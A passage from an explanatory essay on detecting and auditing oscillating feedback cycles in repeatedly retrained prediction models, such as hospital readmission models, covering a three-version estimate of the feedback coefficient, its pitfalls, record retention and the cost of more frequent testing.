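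However, the worst result can be partly bad luck. Suppose 12 versions all harm 5% of patients, and an inspector examines 500 patients under each. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the worst of the 12 results will typically be around 6.6%. A second sample of patients under that version would show whether it is really more harmful.

Averages are even less informative when updates differ between hospitals. If each of 200 hospitals has its own model that alternates between 1% and 9%, and half are at 1% while the others are at 9%, the national figure is 5% in every round. Separate results for each hospital would reveal the problem, but with monthly updates there would be 2,400 versions a year to test.

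### Estimating the feedback from three versions

An inspector can look for a cycle at little cost by running saved versions on the same cases and comparing their predictions. Hardt's method of calculating the feedback coefficient b from three successive versions extends to many predictions. The formula is

b ≈ Σ(earlier change × later change) / Σ(earlier change)²,

where the sums run over all the cases. Suppose that three successive versions give one patient readmission risks of 20%, 50% and 21%, and another patient risks of 40%, 30% and 39%. The first patient's predictions change by +30 and −29 points, and the second's by −10 and +9. The estimate is therefore (−870 − 90)/(900 + 100), or −0.96.

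A value near −1 means each retraining almost undoes the previous one. As with Ricci's potatoes, an estimate this close to −1 can't show whether the swings will grow or fade, but it is a good reason to test several consecutive versions.

The formula can miss longer cycles. If two predictions, drawn as a point on a graph, move round the corners of a square, successive changes are at right angles and the estimate is 0, as if there were no feedback. If they move round an equilateral triangle, the estimate is −0.5, the same as for an alternation that halves every round. In both cycles the changes stay the same size, so an inspector should also record their size.

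A combined estimate can also hide differences between cases. Suppose b is 0.5 for one case and −1 for another, and both predictions first change by the same amount. The combined estimate is −0.25, even though the second prediction will alternate indefinitely. The inspector can avoid this with Hardt's method by calculating b for each case separately, although those estimates will be noisier.

Noise can look like a fading alternation. If a loop has settled but each training run adds a new random error, an unusually high prediction will usually be followed by a lower one. With many predictions, the estimate approaches −(1 − b)/2, which is −0.5 when there is no feedback (b = 0) and −0.25 when the true b is 0.5. Retraining several times on the same data would show how large this noise is.

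Changes outside the loop cause a more serious error. As the earlier seasonal example showed, an environment that alternates between two states can produce an estimate of −1 when b is 0.5. If the outside part of the outcome instead rises by the same amount every round, successive changes in the model eventually become equal, so the estimate approaches 1 for any b between −1 and 1. Both results follow from Hardt's equation for a changing environment, in which each change in the model equals b times the previous change plus the latest shift in the outside part, with a further term if b itself has changed.

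Keeping one version in use for an extra round can help separate these causes. So can a randomised experiment like the one suggested for ChatGPT, in which hospitals are randomly assigned one of two versions to use at the same time. A bad flu season would raise readmissions under both versions but might leave the difference between them almost unchanged. The experiment needs enough hospitals to average out their other differences, and it would be hard to justify if one version were known to be less safe.

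### Keeping old tests and versions

When retraining cycles, an old fault can return without anyone deliberately reintroducing it, so a test may still be needed after several versions in a row have passed it. Old tests take little effort to repeat, but developers can come to know them too well. If a manufacturer tries 20 candidate models on the same cases and releases the best one, some of its apparent advantage will be luck. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data. An outside body could keep some of the cases secret.

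Recorded cases, like the bank's recorded attacks, can't show how people would have responded to a new version, so a manufacturer also needs results from each version while it is in use.

To investigate a suspected cycle, a manufacturer needs the old models, their settings, the data collected under each one, and a record of where and when each was in use. The 2024 guidance refers to a rule that manufacturers keep records for a device's expected life, and for at least two years after its release. With monthly updates, two years would cover 12 repetitions of a cycle of period two, but only two of a cycle of period 12. With yearly updates, the records might include only two versions, one fewer than Hardt's estimate requires. Keeping patient data for longer creates privacy risks, and the FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will remove data that are obsolete or no longer needed. As a compromise,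 manufacturers could keep every model and its predictions for a fixed set of cases that patients have agreed to share.

Stored versions also let a developer withdraw a bad update quickly, but this doesn't end the cycle. In the clipped one-number loop, if a developer replaces the version that predicts 1 with the earlier one that predicts 0, the next ordinary retraining will produce 1 again. To end the cycle, the developer also has to change how the model is retrained, for example by pooling data from several rounds or updating the model only partway.

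### When frequent testing is worth the cost

More frequent testing costs money and can delay useful updates. If a full test costs $50,000, testing every monthly version costs $600,000 a year, while testing twice a year costs $100,000. Manufacturers could also reasonably object that most loops may settle. The simulated lender's loop settled even where the theorem didn't guarantee it would, and the changes in ChatGPT's tone don't establish that its versions follow a cycle.

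To save money, the manufacturer could run every version on a fixed set of cases and do full tests only when the predictions change a lot or the estimate of b is near −1. If the changes keep shrinking, it could test less often, with some tests at random times. This screening needs to count changed decisions as well as changed predictions, because a tiny change near a cut-off can reverse the decision, as it did for the doctor's patients.

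Software that updates continuously has no separate versions to test. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that manufacturers define boundaries the changes must not cross. A manufacturer could also test copies saved at random times, though it might miss faults that appear only briefly.

The value of extra tests depends on how bad the worst phase is. Suppose the readmission model has a new version every month, each serving 10,000 patients. Two tests six months apart would always fall in the same phase. Over a year, the six bad versions would harm 4,800 more patients than the six good ones. If monthly testing led the manufacturer to prevent all of this extra harm, the additional $500,000 would come to about $104 per patient spared. Even if only one such product in 100 had this cycle, the cost across all of them would be about $10,400 per patient spared. If harm instead alternated between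 4.9% and 5.1%, the cost at the same one-in-100 rate would be about $417,000 per patient spared, and the manufacturer could probably prevent more harm by spending the money on something else.
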